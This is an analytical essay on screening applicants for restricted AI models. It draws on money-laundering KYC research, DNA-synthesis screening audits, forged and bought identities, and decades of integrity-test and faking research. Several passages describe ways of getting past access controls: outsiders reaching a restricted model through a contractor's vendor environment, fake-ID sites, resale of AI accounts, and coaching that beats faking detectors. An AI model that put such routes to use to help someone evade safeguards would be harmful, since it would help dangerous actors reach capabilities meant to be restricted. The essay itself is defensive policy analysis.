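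These estimates all divide a sum officials can count by one they have to guess. Agence Europe quotes an EU report that put seizures at between 2.2% and 4.4% of criminal revenue. Seizures are about €4.1 billion at both ends of that range, and the percentage doubles only because estimates of yearly profits in nine criminal markets ran from €92 billion to €188 billion. Levi, Reuter and Halliday (2018), in *Can the AML/CTF systems be evaluated without better data?*, found no credible estimate of the total laundered, worldwide or in any one country. Joffe Trust's *Measuring the scale of UK money laundering* (2026) raises the possibility that the total is "fundamentally unmeasurable". Pol concedes that the data are poor and that his own findings cannot be definitive.

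Researchers also disagree about what success would look like. Ferwerda (2018), in *The Effectiveness of Anti-Money Laundering Policy*, asked officials around the EU what the policy was for. Some said reducing crime, others said confiscating assets, and others said complying with the FATF's recommendations. If the aim is to discourage crime, a seizure rate misses the benefit, because crimes that are prevented leave no proceeds to seize. Counting banks' reports of suspicious transactions is no better. Ferwerda points out that the count could rise because laundering is growing or because banks have become better at spotting it.

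Nazzari and Reuter (2025), in *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?*, reviewed the research and found no evidence that laundering was declining or becoming more difficult or expensive. This is a more serious criticism than a low seizure rate, because these are the effects that defenders of the rules would hope to see. It doesn't prove that the rules do nothing, since laundering might have grown faster without them.

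A bank may also identify a customer correctly and report him, only for the police to have no time for the case, so a seizure rate of 1% doesn't mean that 99% of criminals fooled a bank. Laundering rules also require banks to watch what customers do with their accounts, as well as check their identities. For AI companies, the banking record is more useful as a warning about how firms behave once they have to run checks. TD Bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 to conspiracy charges over money laundering, after failing to monitor $18.3 trillion of transactions in ten years. The Regulatory Review's *Are Anti-Money Laundering Regulations Effective and Worth the Cost?* (2026) notes that the bank's compliance programme had remained adequate on paper.

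*Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (Global Anticorruption Blog, 2025) reports that virtually every large American and western European bank, not just TD Bank, has paid a fine for breaking these rules. Research suggests that if fines affect a bank's share price at all, they raise it. David Lewis, then the FATF's executive secretary, complained in 2019 that checking customers "all too often" becomes "a tick-box process". AI companies have more reason than banks to check carefully, because a catastrophe traced to one of their customers could ruin them. But the reviewer who has two days to decide on an application faces much the same temptation to tick boxes as a bank clerk, and a published list of requirements doesn't show how carefully anyone reads the documents.

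### The 1918 influenza orders

DNA synthesis is a closer comparison, because the seller is trying to keep a dangerous capability from a few customers while serving many honest scientists. Synthesis companies make DNA to order, and some orders could help a customer build a virus. Guidance from HHS (2023), the US health department, recommends that they screen each sequence, verify each customer's identity, and check whether the order is legitimate if a sequence raises concern. The Center for Health Security advises that this last check cover both the individual and the institution.

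In late 2023 a team led by Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tested these precautions with the FBI's approval. The team ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed about 50 million people, from 38 companies. Esvelt (2024) told the US Senate that 36 of them shipped DNA, together enough to make the virus three times over. The buyer used a pseudonym and a false affiliation, and had no ties to influenza research. Quillette's *AI and the Bioweapon Threat* (2026) adds that the organisation named on the orders did no laboratory experiments and that the delivery address had no laboratory. Only one company noticed a possible hazard and asked for proof of biosafety approval.

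Companies that had promised to be careful did little better than the rest. DC Journal reports that 12 of the 13 companies in the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group that screens orders, shipped. By subtraction, 24 of the 25 other companies also shipped.

The students who placed the audit's orders had disguised them in simple ways, so at many companies the screening software probably didn't flag them, and nobody then checked whether the customer had a good reason to buy. The audit shows that a false name and an address without a laboratory did little to raise suspicion when nothing else had prompted the companies to look, but not how they would have treated a customer whose order they had recognised as influenza. AI companies could make the same mistake if they investigated an applicant properly only after a suspicious request. Their trusted-access programmes avoid this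 by checking everyone who applies.

A test with one buyer and one set of disguises cannot establish a general failure rate, and companies may have improved since 2023. According to EBRC's *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening*, a US executive order that year acknowledged that there was no way to assess how well synthesis screening worked. Customer checks still vary between companies, and a contributor to The Scientist wants a single federal standard with audits and penalties.

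Some companies already go much further and telephone the customer's local biosafety authority to ask whether the customer may work with the organism in question. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (2024) describes SecureDNA, a way to automate this check. A biosafety officer approves the work using a personal security key, and members of the laboratory can then order the approved DNA, which the manufacturer ships only to the laboratory's registered address. The address requirement provides much of the security, because a thief who stole a researcher's login would still have to intercept a parcel, whereas an AI model's answer goes to whoever is logged in.

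Audits like these could also measure how often AI companies' screening admits impostors, a figure the companies lack. A company could hire outsiders to apply under invented identities and count how many get access. This would not measure how often screening admits attackers who apply under their own names, since no tester can be a genuine first-time attacker.

### Forged, bought and borrowed identities

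Forged identity documents have become cheap. *The Confessions of an AI Fraud Kingpin* (Cox, 2026) profiles Yuriy Nazarenko, a Ukrainian who used to spend up to a week on one high-quality fake. He then built OnlyFake, a website that automated the work and later used generative AI. For $15, customers could order a realistic photograph of a passport or driving licence that seemed to be lying on somebody's sofa or desk. The site made more than $1 million, and its customers included North Koreans posing as foreign IT workers. Nazarenko pleaded guilty in the United States and served a year in prison. By then the site had imitators, and the FBI closed some of them.

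Those sales show that there is demand for fakes, but not how often the fakes worked. A live selfie should catch someone who submits another person's document, but it is less useful against an invented name printed beside the applicant's own face. A stronger defence is to have the applicant's phone read the chip in a modern passport. The issuing government has digitally signed the chip's data, and a forger who makes pictures can't produce a valid signature for a person who doesn't exist. Requiring a chip shuts out honest applicants whose documents lack one, and it doesn't stop an attacker who has a genuine passport.

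Other people buy an account. Belyi (2026), in *Код вне доступа* ("Code out of reach"), an article in the Russian newspaper Izvestia, reports that fraudsters have begun selling fake Claude accounts to Russians, who overpay for logins that may not work. Some of these buyers are victims of fraud, and an ordinary Claude account is very different from an approved place in a trusted-access programme. Still, the trade shows that people whom a company excludes will pay to get round the exclusion. An approved account would presumably sell for more, and requiring a physical security key would not prevent the sale, because a willing seller could hand over the key too.

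The best-known case of borrowed access involves Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic restricted to its Project Glasswing partners in April 2026. Bloomberg reported that a small group of outsiders had been using the model since its release, had not used it for cyberattacks, and still had access. According to Fortune (2026), they got in partly because one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group communicated through a private Discord channel and gained access on the day Anthropic announced Glasswing, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*.

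Anthropic confirmed only part of this. It told reporters that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" (Jungco, 2026, *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI*). According to The Next Web, Anthropic had found no evidence that its core systems were affected. The details about the group therefore come from Bloomberg's reporting.

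If that reporting is right, the outsiders came in through a supplier and never applied for access, so the incident was not a failure of Anthropic's vetting in the ordinary sense. Anthropic had chosen its partners with great care. The contractor would very likely have passed an identity check, and his friends never faced one.

Security specialists were already worried about this kind of leak. For *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) consulted 39 experts on the risks of letting outside evaluators test unreleased or restricted models. The seven risks they list include stolen credentials and access that continues after it should have ended. The list is based on expert judgement, not a count of incidents, so it doesn't show how common leaks are. Still, each contractor, evaluator or administrator with access is another person an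 attacker could bribe or befriend.

### What identity checks are good for

Supporters of KYC can accept all of this and still think the checks may be worthwhile, even if a determined attacker can beat them. They argue that checks make access harder for attackers, stop banned users from coming back, and help the police afterwards. The evidence for these benefits is uneven.

The shell-company experiment offers some evidence that identity checks raise costs for criminals. The apparent link to terrorism raised the number of agents a customer would have to approach to get an anonymous company from about 12 to about 18. In several countries that regulate their agents, the agents almost always asked for documents. Across countries, agents behaved better where laws were stricter, and Findley and colleagues found that differences in the laws accounted for about 17% of the variation. That is a correlation,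 but together with the near-perfect records in some regulated countries, it suggests that an enforced check can make anonymity quite hard to buy. Nazzari and Reuter's finding that laundering has not become more expensive points the other way. Both could be true if criminals who cannot get an anonymous company in one country get one in another.

A request for a passport may be enough to deter a casual troublemaker. Biosecurity specialists make a similar argument. IFP, an American think tank, estimates that screening by roughly 80% of commercial DNA suppliers would meaningfully reduce risk, provided that attackers can't tell which suppliers screen. An open letter reposted by HEAL Security goes further and states that "awareness of traceability itself deters misuse", but it gives no data. The claim seems plausible for people who fear prison, though it would be difficult to test by experiment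 because people deterred by the check never attempt it.

These studies also don't test the argument about banned users. Most people have one face and one or two passports, so a company that keeps enough information to recognise a person can refuse them a second time. How well a ban works depends on the price and quality of forgeries, and on whether the next AI company the person tries knows about the ban. AI companies could measure part of this by counting how many new applicants match someone they have already removed.

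The evidence is strongest for prosecution. Nazzari and Reuter, who otherwise criticise the system harshly, accept that it helps the authorities enforce the law against criminal enterprises. In the United States, reports from banks and casinos frequently support investigations of drug traffickers and people smugglers by adding details or corroborating what the police already suspect. These reports come mostly from monitoring accounts, but they are of little use unless the name on the account is real. Without an identity check, as one company-formation agent told Findley and colleagues, "no information is taken, so none can be given".

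Traffickers and smugglers move money for years, which gives investigators time to collect reports and act on them, but someone who wants a model's help with a single attack may be finished before anyone starts investigating.

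## Do integrity tests predict who will do harm?

A company learns almost nothing about an applicant's intentions from an identity check. Employers face a similar problem when they hire someone to run a till or a warehouse, and some have used integrity tests since at least 1951. If one of these cheap questionnaires could pick out likely wrongdoers, it would fill the largest gap in AI companies' checks. There are decades of data on how well they work.

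### Two kinds of test

Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt (1992) sort integrity tests into two kinds in *Meta-Analysis of Integrity Tests*, a report for an American defence centre that researches personnel security. Overt tests ask directly about dishonesty. An item might read: "A cashier borrows $20 from the till and puts it back the next morning. Should the shop sack her?" Some also ask what applicants have done themselves, such as how much they have taken from past employers. The theory is that people who steal tend to think stealing is common and forgivable.

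Personality-based tests are designed so that their purpose isn't obvious. An item might ask whether the applicant agrees with the statement "I usually pack my bag the night before a trip". One such answer can't identify a thief, but publishers expect a pattern of careless or hostile answers to correlate with many kinds of trouble at work, including theft, absence, drug use and violence.

Publishers say that their personality-based tests measure many traits, from moral reasoning to energy level. Ones and colleagues suspect that both personality-based and overt tests mostly measure conscientiousness, meaning how dependable, careful and responsible someone is. They noticed that overt tests, which are meant to detect thieves, predicted general bad behaviour better than they predicted theft.

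### How researchers validate a test

The most convincing way to validate an integrity test is to give it to job applicants, wait until those hired have worked for some time, and see whether the low scorers behaved worse. The correlation between scores and behaviour is the test's validity coefficient. Many researchers take a shortcut by testing current employees and collecting information about their behaviour at the same time.

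Researchers also have to choose what to predict. Two common choices are a supervisor's rating of job performance and counterproductive work behaviour, which is conduct that harms an employer or colleagues, such as theft, sabotage or unexcused absence. The second is closer to what an AI company cares about, but it is hard to measure because people hide it. Researchers can check personnel records, ask supervisors and colleagues, or ask the people themselves. *Pre-employment integrity testing across multiple industries*, for example, compared the scores of 2,456 Israeli job applicants with the misconduct they reported, and found a significant correlation in all eight industries it covered. Such studies are quick because researchers don't have to wait to see what applicants do in their new jobs.

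Researchers then adjust the raw correlation for problems that would make even a good test look weak. For instance, two supervisors often disagree about the same employee, so no test can match their ratings closely. To compensate, researchers divide the correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability, which would be 1 if supervisors always agreed. With a raw correlation of 0.25 and a reliability of 0.52, the adjusted correlation is 0.25/√0.52, or about 0.35.

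### Two reviews, two answers

Psychologists disagree about how well the tests work, mainly because two large reviews reached different conclusions. In *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities* (1993), Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt pooled 665 validity coefficients based on 576,460 data points. They estimated the validity of integrity tests for predicting supervisors' ratings at 0.41, but that figure comes from only 23 studies, in which 6,674 applicants took a test and supervisors rated them later.

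*The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests* (Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues, 2012) pooled 104 studies that met stricter standards and found correlations of 0.15 with job performance and 0.32 with counterproductive work behaviour. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the differences between people that the test accounts for, so a correlation of 0.41 with job performance would account for about 17% of the differences, and 0.15 for about 2%.

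| What the test predicts | Ones and colleagues | Van Iddekinge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance, all studies | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| Job performance, applicants followed over time | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Misconduct, all studies | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Misconduct that people admit to | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Misconduct from other sources | 0.32 | 0.11 (other people's reports), 0.15 (employee records) |

The bottom two rows matter most for access screening. In both reviews, the tests appeared to predict misconduct much better when people reported their own than when the information came from anyone else. In the earlier example of 200 employees, half of whom will break a serious rule, a coefficient of 0.42 means that 71 of the 100 people the test labels risky would break one. With a coefficient of 0.15, 57 or 58 would, compared with 50 if people were labelled at random.

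Ones, Schmidt and Viswesvaran (2012) replied to the 2012 review in the same issue of the journal. Their paper, *Integrity tests predict counterproductive work behaviors and job performance well*, argued that the review's conclusions "cannot be considered accurate or reliable". They objected that it covered only part of the available data and counted some scales that were not integrity tests. They also thought it a serious weakness that the review had not broken the data down by several factors at once, which is a reasonable complaint. In their own data, for example, most studies that relied on admissions also collected everything at the same time, so a simple comparison can attribute the effect of one feature to the other.

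Harris, Jones and colleagues (2012), writing for the test publishers, raised different objections in *Test Publishers' Perspective on "An Updated Meta-Analysis"*. They welcomed the review's confirmation of a link with misconduct, but complained that it left out laboratory experiments, comparisons between contrasting groups, and studies of whole workplaces. They also said it overlooked that employers normally use the tests alongside other ways of assessing applicants.

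Those exclusions seem right if the aim is to predict what individuals will do. If a chain of shops introduces a test and its losses fall, the test may have kept thieves out, or staff may have stolen less because they saw that management was taking theft seriously. Ones and colleagues had themselves written in 1992 that falling losses and comparisons of criminals with other people were not convincing evidence on their own that a test works in hiring.

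Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues (2012) replied in *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency* that only about 30% of the older studies they could obtain met their standards. Some of the excluded research compared test scores with polygraph (lie detector) results and reported validities as high as 0.80. Such a figure shows that two ways of judging honesty agree with each other, but not that either can identify people who steal.

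The weaker studies apparently don't explain the whole disagreement between the two reviews. Sackett and Schmitt (2012), in *On Reconciling Conflicting Meta-Analytic Findings Regarding Integrity Test Validity*, compared only the best studies in each review, those that tested applicants, followed them over time and did not rely on self-reports, and the results still differed. Sackett and Schmitt thought the exclusions, the statistical corrections and chance were all unlikely explanations. They could not find the real one because neither review had listed all the estimates it used.

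### Does correcting for restricted range explain the gap?

Part of the argument was about a correction for restricted range. Suppose a shop hires only people who score well on a test and later checks whether their scores predicted theft. The low scorers, who might have stolen the most, never worked there. The correlation among the people it hired therefore understates how well the test would predict theft among all applicants, so researchers adjust it upward.

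How much reviewers should scale up the correlation depends on how the employer hired. In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues calculate that if an employer hires the top half of applicants on the test alone, the correction should raise the correlation by 67%. If the employer hired people on some other basis and tested them afterwards, the correction should usually be below 10%. Reviewers had often applied the large correction to both kinds of study. Sackett and colleagues, who admit making the same mistake, concluded that psychologists had substantially overestimated how well many hiring methods work, including intelligence tests and interviews.

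Integrity tests held up fairly well. Sackett and colleagues accepted the correction behind the 1993 figure of 0.41, because that figure came from applicants and Ones and colleagues had information on the range of scores from 79 studies. They even raised the result slightly, to 0.44. The matching figure from the 2012 review was 0.18. The 1993 and 2012 figures each rested on about 7,000 people. The gap between them existed before any correction, since the raw correlations averaged 0.25 in the 1993 analysis and 0.11 in the 2012 review.

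*Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation* (Oh, Le and Roth, 2023) has since challenged the advice not to correct studies of current employees. The dispute matters for other hiring methods, but it would hardly change these two figures, because both come from studies of applicants.

Sackett and colleagues settled on 0.31, the average of the two reviews weighted by the number of people in each. This is a sensible figure if there is no way of knowing which review is right, but nobody has managed to reconcile the two results, and if one is badly wrong, so is the average. The validity also varies a lot between workplaces. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports a standard deviation of 0.20 around the 0.31, which means the true value would be below 0.05 in roughly one workplace in ten. An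 AI company would not know in advance whether its own workplace was one of these.

### Self-reports and publishers' data

Self-reports can make an integrity test look better than it is because the same person both answers the test and reports the misconduct. Someone who is frank about their faults will tend to score worse on the test and also admit to more misconduct, while someone who hides them will look good on both. The problem is worse with overt tests because some of them ask about past theft, and a researcher who then asks about it again is bound to find a correlation. In one group of studies in the 1992 report, current employees took an overt test and reported their own misconduct at about the same time, and the corrected correlation was 0.99. The two questionnaires far more likely measured nearly the same thing than the test measured character almost perfectly.

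Personnel records, by contrast, make the correlation too low, because most employers don't catch every thief and some of the people with clean records have stolen. Ones and colleagues cite research on young offenders in which what people admitted correlated at about 0.50 with what they had actually done, so admissions have some value. The true validity for ordinary misconduct is probably between the figures from records and those from self-reports.

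For access screening, figures based on records and reports from other people deserve more weight than figures based on admissions. Studies that rely on admissions count only the misconduct people are willing to admit, so they are a poor guide to an attacker applying for a restricted model, who has every reason to hide it. Whether applicants can fake their answers on the test is a separate problem.

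The other worry is that companies that sell integrity tests produced much of the research on them. For job performance, Van Iddekinge and colleagues found a validity of 0.27 in studies by test publishers and 0.12 in studies by others. Publishers might report only the results that make their products look good. But publishers could also have better access to large employers or run their studies more carefully, and Ones and colleagues argue that the gap alone cannot prove bias.

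The 1993 review depended heavily on data from test publishers. Only 247 of the 665 coefficients came from the published literature or published reviews of it, and some publishers sent computer printouts that nobody had written up. Ones and colleagues compared published and unpublished studies and found practically no difference in validity. This suggests that journals weren't favouring studies with high validities, but it doesn't settle whether test publishers' own studies are too favourable, because those studies can appear in journals too. Test publishers are still doing this research. *Normal and Derailing Personality Predictors of Counterproductive Work Behaviors* (Boudreaux, Muller and colleagues, 2026) has four authors, three of whom work for Hogan Assessment Systems, whose personality tests they studied.

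### From petty theft to catastrophe

Even if the higher estimates are right, they concern a different kind of behaviour from the one AI companies fear. *From exclusion to deviance*, a study of nurses, describes a widely used questionnaire whose 19 items include being rude to someone at work and taking property without permission. People rate how often they do each thing, from 1 for "never" to 5 for "daily". The questionnaire suits behaviour that many people do occasionally. Someone who plans to release a pathogen could truthfully answer "never" to every item, since the plan requires only one act, which they haven't yet committed.

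The closest research to this problem compares how well integrity tests predict general misconduct and theft. When employers gave overt tests to applicants and later identified misconduct from sources other than confessions, the 1992 report put the validity at 0.39 for general misconduct but only 0.13 for theft. Part of the gap could be because employers catch so few thieves, but when Ones and colleagues assumed that theft records were very unreliable, the figure rose only to 0.20. Theft is far more common than an attack on a power grid, and nobody knows whether validity would fall further for something that rare and extreme.

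Integrity tests might even work better for spotting people who are willing to kill thousands than for spotting pilferers, because would-be killers may differ more from everyone else. That is a fair reason to do the research. But attackers differ from each other, since one may want money, another may want revenge, and a third may be following a government's orders. A questionnaire that detected the first might well miss the other two.

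If Ones and colleagues are right that integrity tests mostly measure conscientiousness, the attackers most likely to succeed may do well on them, because a complicated attack takes planning, patience and attention to detail. The careless attackers whom the tests screen out would probably have failed anyway. Measuring conscientiousness would be more useful for judging whether honest users will keep their access secure, since a careless employee is presumably more likely to lend a colleague their login or leave a security key on a train.

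The people who took the tests also differ from applicants for restricted AI capabilities. About three-quarters of the coefficients in the 1992 report came from service industries, especially retail. For misconduct in highly complex jobs, the average validity was 0.68, higher than in simpler jobs, but this average is based on only 21 coefficients and 2,246 people. Ones and colleagues say it may not support firm conclusions.

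Security researchers would be especially hard to test. An overt test treats a relaxed attitude to rule-breaking as a warning sign, but penetration testers break into systems for a living, with permission, and many will have learned by using software in ways its makers never intended. A company that used a test designed for shop assistants might refuse access to some of the people who are best at finding flaws. Test publishers could write new questions for this profession, but would have to validate them from scratch.

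An employer also learns a lot about a new recruit after the test. It can start the person on less sensitive work, and colleagues may notice if something seems wrong. An AI company mostly deals with strangers, and it may never learn more about them than what they type into a model. It would also have to test everyone an approved organisation later adds.

Integrity tests are also harder to defend in access screening than in hiring, because an AI company may not have to limit how many applicants it approves. Critics have long complained that when few applicants are dishonest, most of those a test rejects are innocent. Ones and colleagues reply that an employer with more applicants than jobs has to turn people away anyway, and that without the test it would reject just as many honest people for some other reason, perhaps a worse one. This is a good answer for a shop with 50 applicants for five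 jobs. But Anthropic sets no default limit on the number of users in its Defense Access tier. A company in that position could approve every applicant who passed its other checks, so an honest person who failed an integrity test would lose access only because of the test.

### Why an AI company could not validate the test

To find out whether an integrity test worked, an AI company would have to give it to applicants, approve them regardless of their scores, and wait to see who carried out an attack. No company could responsibly do that with a capability it believed might help someone kill thousands of people.

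There would also be far too few known attackers to calculate a meaningful correlation. The earlier example had only ten among 10,000 applicants, and a company might never identify most of them. Anthropic's report of September 2026 covered just five scientists, whose intentions are unclear, so some of them may not be attackers.

Researchers could instead test people in prison for cyber attacks or terrorism and compare them with the public. This would be easier, but it has a weakness that Ones and colleagues noted in comparisons of criminals with other people. Prisoners have already been caught, their answers can't get them access to a restricted model, and prison itself may have changed them. Even a test that perfectly distinguished prisoners from the public could therefore fail to distinguish an attacker from an honest biologist.

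Companies could collect data on minor breaches, such as sharing an account or giving false information on a form. These are probably common enough to study, and a test that predicted them might help a company decide which organisations to supervise more closely. But someone who shares an account to save money is very different from someone who wants to shut down a hospital, and a company would be guessing if it treated a test's success at predicting account sharing as evidence that it could predict such an attack.

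### Dark personality traits

Integrity tests were built for ordinary workplaces, so a company might prefer to measure cruelty or callousness directly. Psychologists often group four "dark" traits together: narcissism, psychopathy, sadism, and Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate people coldly for one's own benefit). At the opposite end of the scale, the HEXACO model of personality includes honesty-humility, which describes people who are sincere and fair and don't exploit others.

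These traits predict misconduct at work. Pletzer, Oostrom and colleagues pooled 29 studies in *Comparing domain- and facet-level relations of the HEXACO personality model*. They found that fairness, the part of honesty-humility that measures the tendency to avoid fraud and cheating, alone explained almost as much of the difference in misconduct as all six of the model's broad traits combined. Fairness is also the part that most resembles an overt integrity test, so the result suggests that asking people quite directly about cheating works better than measuring their personality broadly, at least when they answer honestly.

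In *Validation of the Italian version of the Dark Tetrad at Work scale*, sadism scores correlated at 0.64 with mistreating people at work and 0.54 with harming the organisation. The figures for psychopathy were 0.56 and 0.59. Machiavellianism had a weaker link, at 0.37 for both, and narcissism had almost none. The strongest of these correlations are higher than almost anything in the integrity-test reviews, but both the traits and the misconduct were measured by questionnaire, so the correlations may be inflated like those from other self-reports. The results for narcissism also suggest that a combined score for "darkness" could be misleading, because it would penalise people for a trait that barely predicted misconduct in this sample.

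Roth and Klehe (2025), in *The Enemy Within One's Own Ranks*, combined 166 samples, totaling 49,350 people, to study psychopathy at work. People with stronger psychopathic traits tended to behave worse, but PsyPost's *Researchers confirm the detrimental effects of psychopathic traits on job performance* reports that this was mostly due to secondary psychopathic traits. That term generally refers to the impulsive, unstable side of psychopathy rather than the cold, calculating side. If so, the research is best at predicting trouble from people who act without thinking. The cold side is probably more relevant to a patient attacker, and its link to misconduct appears to be weaker.

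### Could anyone build a manipulation-proof test of malevolence?

Some people who work on catastrophic risks propose developing "manipulation-proof" measures of malevolence, which would work even on someone trying to look kind. They point out that dictators with narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits were behind some of the worst atrocities in history, and that advanced technology could let such people do even more damage. The measures would be aimed mainly at politicians, heads of companies and staff at AI laboratories, but could in principle also screen people who apply for access to a dangerous capability.

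One approach is to record responses that people find hard to control. Researchers have measured the brain's electrical activity when people see frightened faces, how much their pupils widen at unpleasant pictures, and how strongly they blink when startled. On average, people with callous or psychopathic traits respond somewhat differently on some of these measures. Many of the differences are small, and even supporters of the approach don't think any one measure would be useful alone. They hope to combine several measures whose errors are unrelated, so that a person missed by one would still stand out on the others.

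A test like this would need equipment and trained staff, which rules it out for thousands of online applicants. It might be practical for the 25 people an organisation can normally add to Anthropic's highest tier. Supporters argue that the idea is worth researching, and that the research would cost fairly little compared with the harm it might prevent. But measures that are hard to fake also tend to be noisier, so a questionnaire that a determined liar could cheat may still predict most people's behaviour better than measuring their pupils would.

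Another approach is to test people's behaviour without telling them. Some police forces stage situations that give an officer a chance to be dishonest and watch what happens. An AI company could similarly have an investigator pose as a criminal and offer a member money for access. This would be expensive, and people would resent it if they found out, but unlike any questionnaire, it would show what someone does when tempted. It would work best on members who might sell their access and would reveal little about someone who already had an attack in mind and didn't need a buyer.

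All these personality tests measure traits, which change slowly, whereas an intention to attack can form in a few weeks. More accurate tests would have the same limitation. Most people with psychopathic traits never attempt mass violence, and some people who do attempt it may be fairly ordinary apart from a grievance or a cause. The virologist whose institute closed her programme could have passed even the best imaginable test of malevolence a year earlier without lying. If she has since become angry at her employer but her general character has not changed, she might still pass it without lying today.

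## Can applicants fake good intentions or be coached to pass?

A questionnaire about honesty only works if people answer it honestly. Faking means answering to look better than one is, and coaching means being taught how to pass a test. Psychologists have studied both for decades, mostly among people applying for ordinary jobs. Few doubt that people can fake, but they disagree about how much real applicants do it and whether it harms hiring decisions. An AI company would worry more narrowly about how well an attacker could fake, and an attacker has an unusually good reason to try.

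### What people can do and what applicants do

Researchers measure faking in two main ways. In the first, they ask volunteers to answer as if they badly wanted a job, then compare their scores with honest ones from the same volunteers or a separate group. This shows how much people can fake. In the second, they compare real applicants with people who have nothing to gain from a good score, often current employees. This better reflects what applicants actually do, but the two groups' scores may also differ for other reasons, such as the employer having already selected the employees.

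Both kinds of study report a standardised difference, written *d*. It is the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. If *d* is 0.5, the average faker scores higher than about 69% of honest people.

*Meta-Analyses of Fakability Estimates* (Viswesvaran and Ones, 1999) pooled experiments in which researchers told people to fake their answers on personality tests. People raised their scores by about 0.5 standard deviations when researchers compared separate groups, and by about 0.7 when the same people answered twice. Real applicants seem to exaggerate a little less. *A Meta-analytic Investigation of Applicant Faking on Personality Measures* (Birkeland, Manson and colleagues, 2006) pooled 33 studies and found that applicants scored 0.45 standard deviations higher than non-applicants on conscientiousness and 0.44 higher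 on emotional stability, but only 0.13 higher on openness and 0.11 on extraversion. The pattern changed substantially for some jobs, such as sales, which suggests that applicants exaggerate the traits they think the job requires.

The most convincing field studies test the same people twice, once as real applicants and once when nothing depends on the result. *Faking by actual applicants on personality tests* (Hu and Connelly, 2021) covers 20 such studies. People scored moderately higher when they were applying for something, so applicants don't score higher than employees just because they are different people.

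These averages include many people who don't fake at all. Hogrefe's *Faking Personality Assessment*, a review by a test publisher, cites research in which 32% of respondents admitted exaggerating their good traits on questionnaires and 15% admitted giving outright false answers. The real shares may be higher, since someone who lies on a test may also lie in a survey about it. Still, *What if applicants knew how personality tests are scored?* notes that researchers have mostly neglected the question of why applicants don't fake more, when faking looks fairly simple for anyone who knows how the scoring works.

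Ordinary applicants presumably fake less than people instructed to fake partly because most of them dislike lying or fear getting caught. Neither would restrain an attacker much. Someone prepared to shut down a hospital is unlikely to feel bad about lying on a form, and the usual penalty for getting caught is a refusal, which they might have received anyway if they had answered honestly. Experiments that instruct volunteers to fake are therefore a better guide to attackers than studies of ordinary applicants, but even they may underestimate how well attackers would fake, because the volunteers had little reason to prepare.

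### Coaching for integrity tests

Most of this research concerns general personality tests, but a few experiments have looked at integrity tests and at coaching. *The Susceptibility of Overt and Covert Integrity Tests to Coaching and Faking* describes one with five groups. The first group just took the tests, and the second tried to look good without help. The other three were coached for the overt test, the covert (personality-based) test, or both. The coaching gave them simple rules and advice on how to avoid being caught by the extra questions that publishers include to detect faking. Everyone took both integrity tests and an intelligence test.

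Coaching raised scores on the overt test a lot, much more than telling people to fake did. Apparently nobody could beat the covert test, with or without coaching. This is some evidence for using tests that hide their purpose, although it comes from one experiment with one test of each kind.

A later experiment on both kinds of integrity test gave a different result. Coached people did no better than people who were only told to make a good impression, which suggests that most people can guess what an honest person would say. But the coached group mostly avoided claiming implausible virtues, which are supposed to reveal faking. In another experiment, 192 people all tried to fake a general personality test. Coaching raised scores by a further 0.76 on average, but raised scores on the scale meant to detect faking by only 0.06.

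The experiments gave different results for how much coaching raises scores, but in the two later ones it helped people fake without looking as if they were faking. That would matter more to an attacker than a higher score, because an attacker only needs a score that doesn't attract scrutiny.

### The case that faking hardly matters

Several prominent researchers think the problem is overblown. Ones and Viswesvaran (1998) reviewed the evidence in *The Effects of Social Desirability and Faking on Personality and Integrity Assessment* and concluded that the wish to look good "is not much of a concern" when employers use personality and integrity tests. Salgado, a psychologist at the University of Santiago de Compostela, likewise finds that this wish inflates scores by 0.38 standard deviations on average but doesn't affect how well they predict behaviour at work.

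Inflated scores can still predict what applicants later do. If every applicant adds ten points, their order stays the same, and so does the correlation between their scores and their later behavior. Even if some add more than others, the scores can still correlate with later behavior as long as the additions are small compared with the real differences between people.

Newer reviews are less reassuring. Speer, Delacruz and colleagues matched 80 pairs of samples in *Evaluating the Impact of Faking on the Criterion‐Related Validity of Personality Assessments*. In each pair, one group answered honestly and the other had a reason to fake. Tests kept between 64% and 72% of their validity in the second group, and validity fell among real applicants as well as in experiments. Loy, Christiansen and colleagues found a steeper drop in *Personality Test Validity Differs Between Low‐Stakes and High‐Stakes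 Employment Settings*. In their matched studies, validity was 0.27 when little depended on the test and 0.12 when a lot did. The gap was much smaller in their unmatched studies, 0.17 against 0.13. It is not obvious which comparison to trust, but the matched one probably deserves more weight because matching removes differences between the tests and jobs involved. Even so, Speer and colleagues stress that the tests generally stay useful to employers.

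In *The “g” in Faking*, Geiger, Olderbak and colleagues (2018) offer a less comforting explanation of why validity survives, arguing that it points to the importance of intelligence in faking well. Clever people are better at working out what an employer wants and giving it consistently over a hundred questions. They also tend to be better at their jobs, so a faked score can still predict job performance, for a reason unrelated to character. The five-group experiment fits this explanation, since integrity scores tended to rise with intelligence among the people who had faked or received coaching.

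An employer may not care why an integrity test works, but an AI company would have to. Intelligence is no evidence of good intentions, and if faking turns the test partly into an intelligence test, the company would give better scores to cleverer attackers, who are more dangerous.

### Why averages are the wrong comfort

The usual reply to Ones and Viswesvaran is that faking can change who gets hired even when it hardly changes the correlation across all applicants. Employers usually hire the people at the top of the list or above a cut-off score, and a few applicants who exaggerate heavily can take the top places from honest people.

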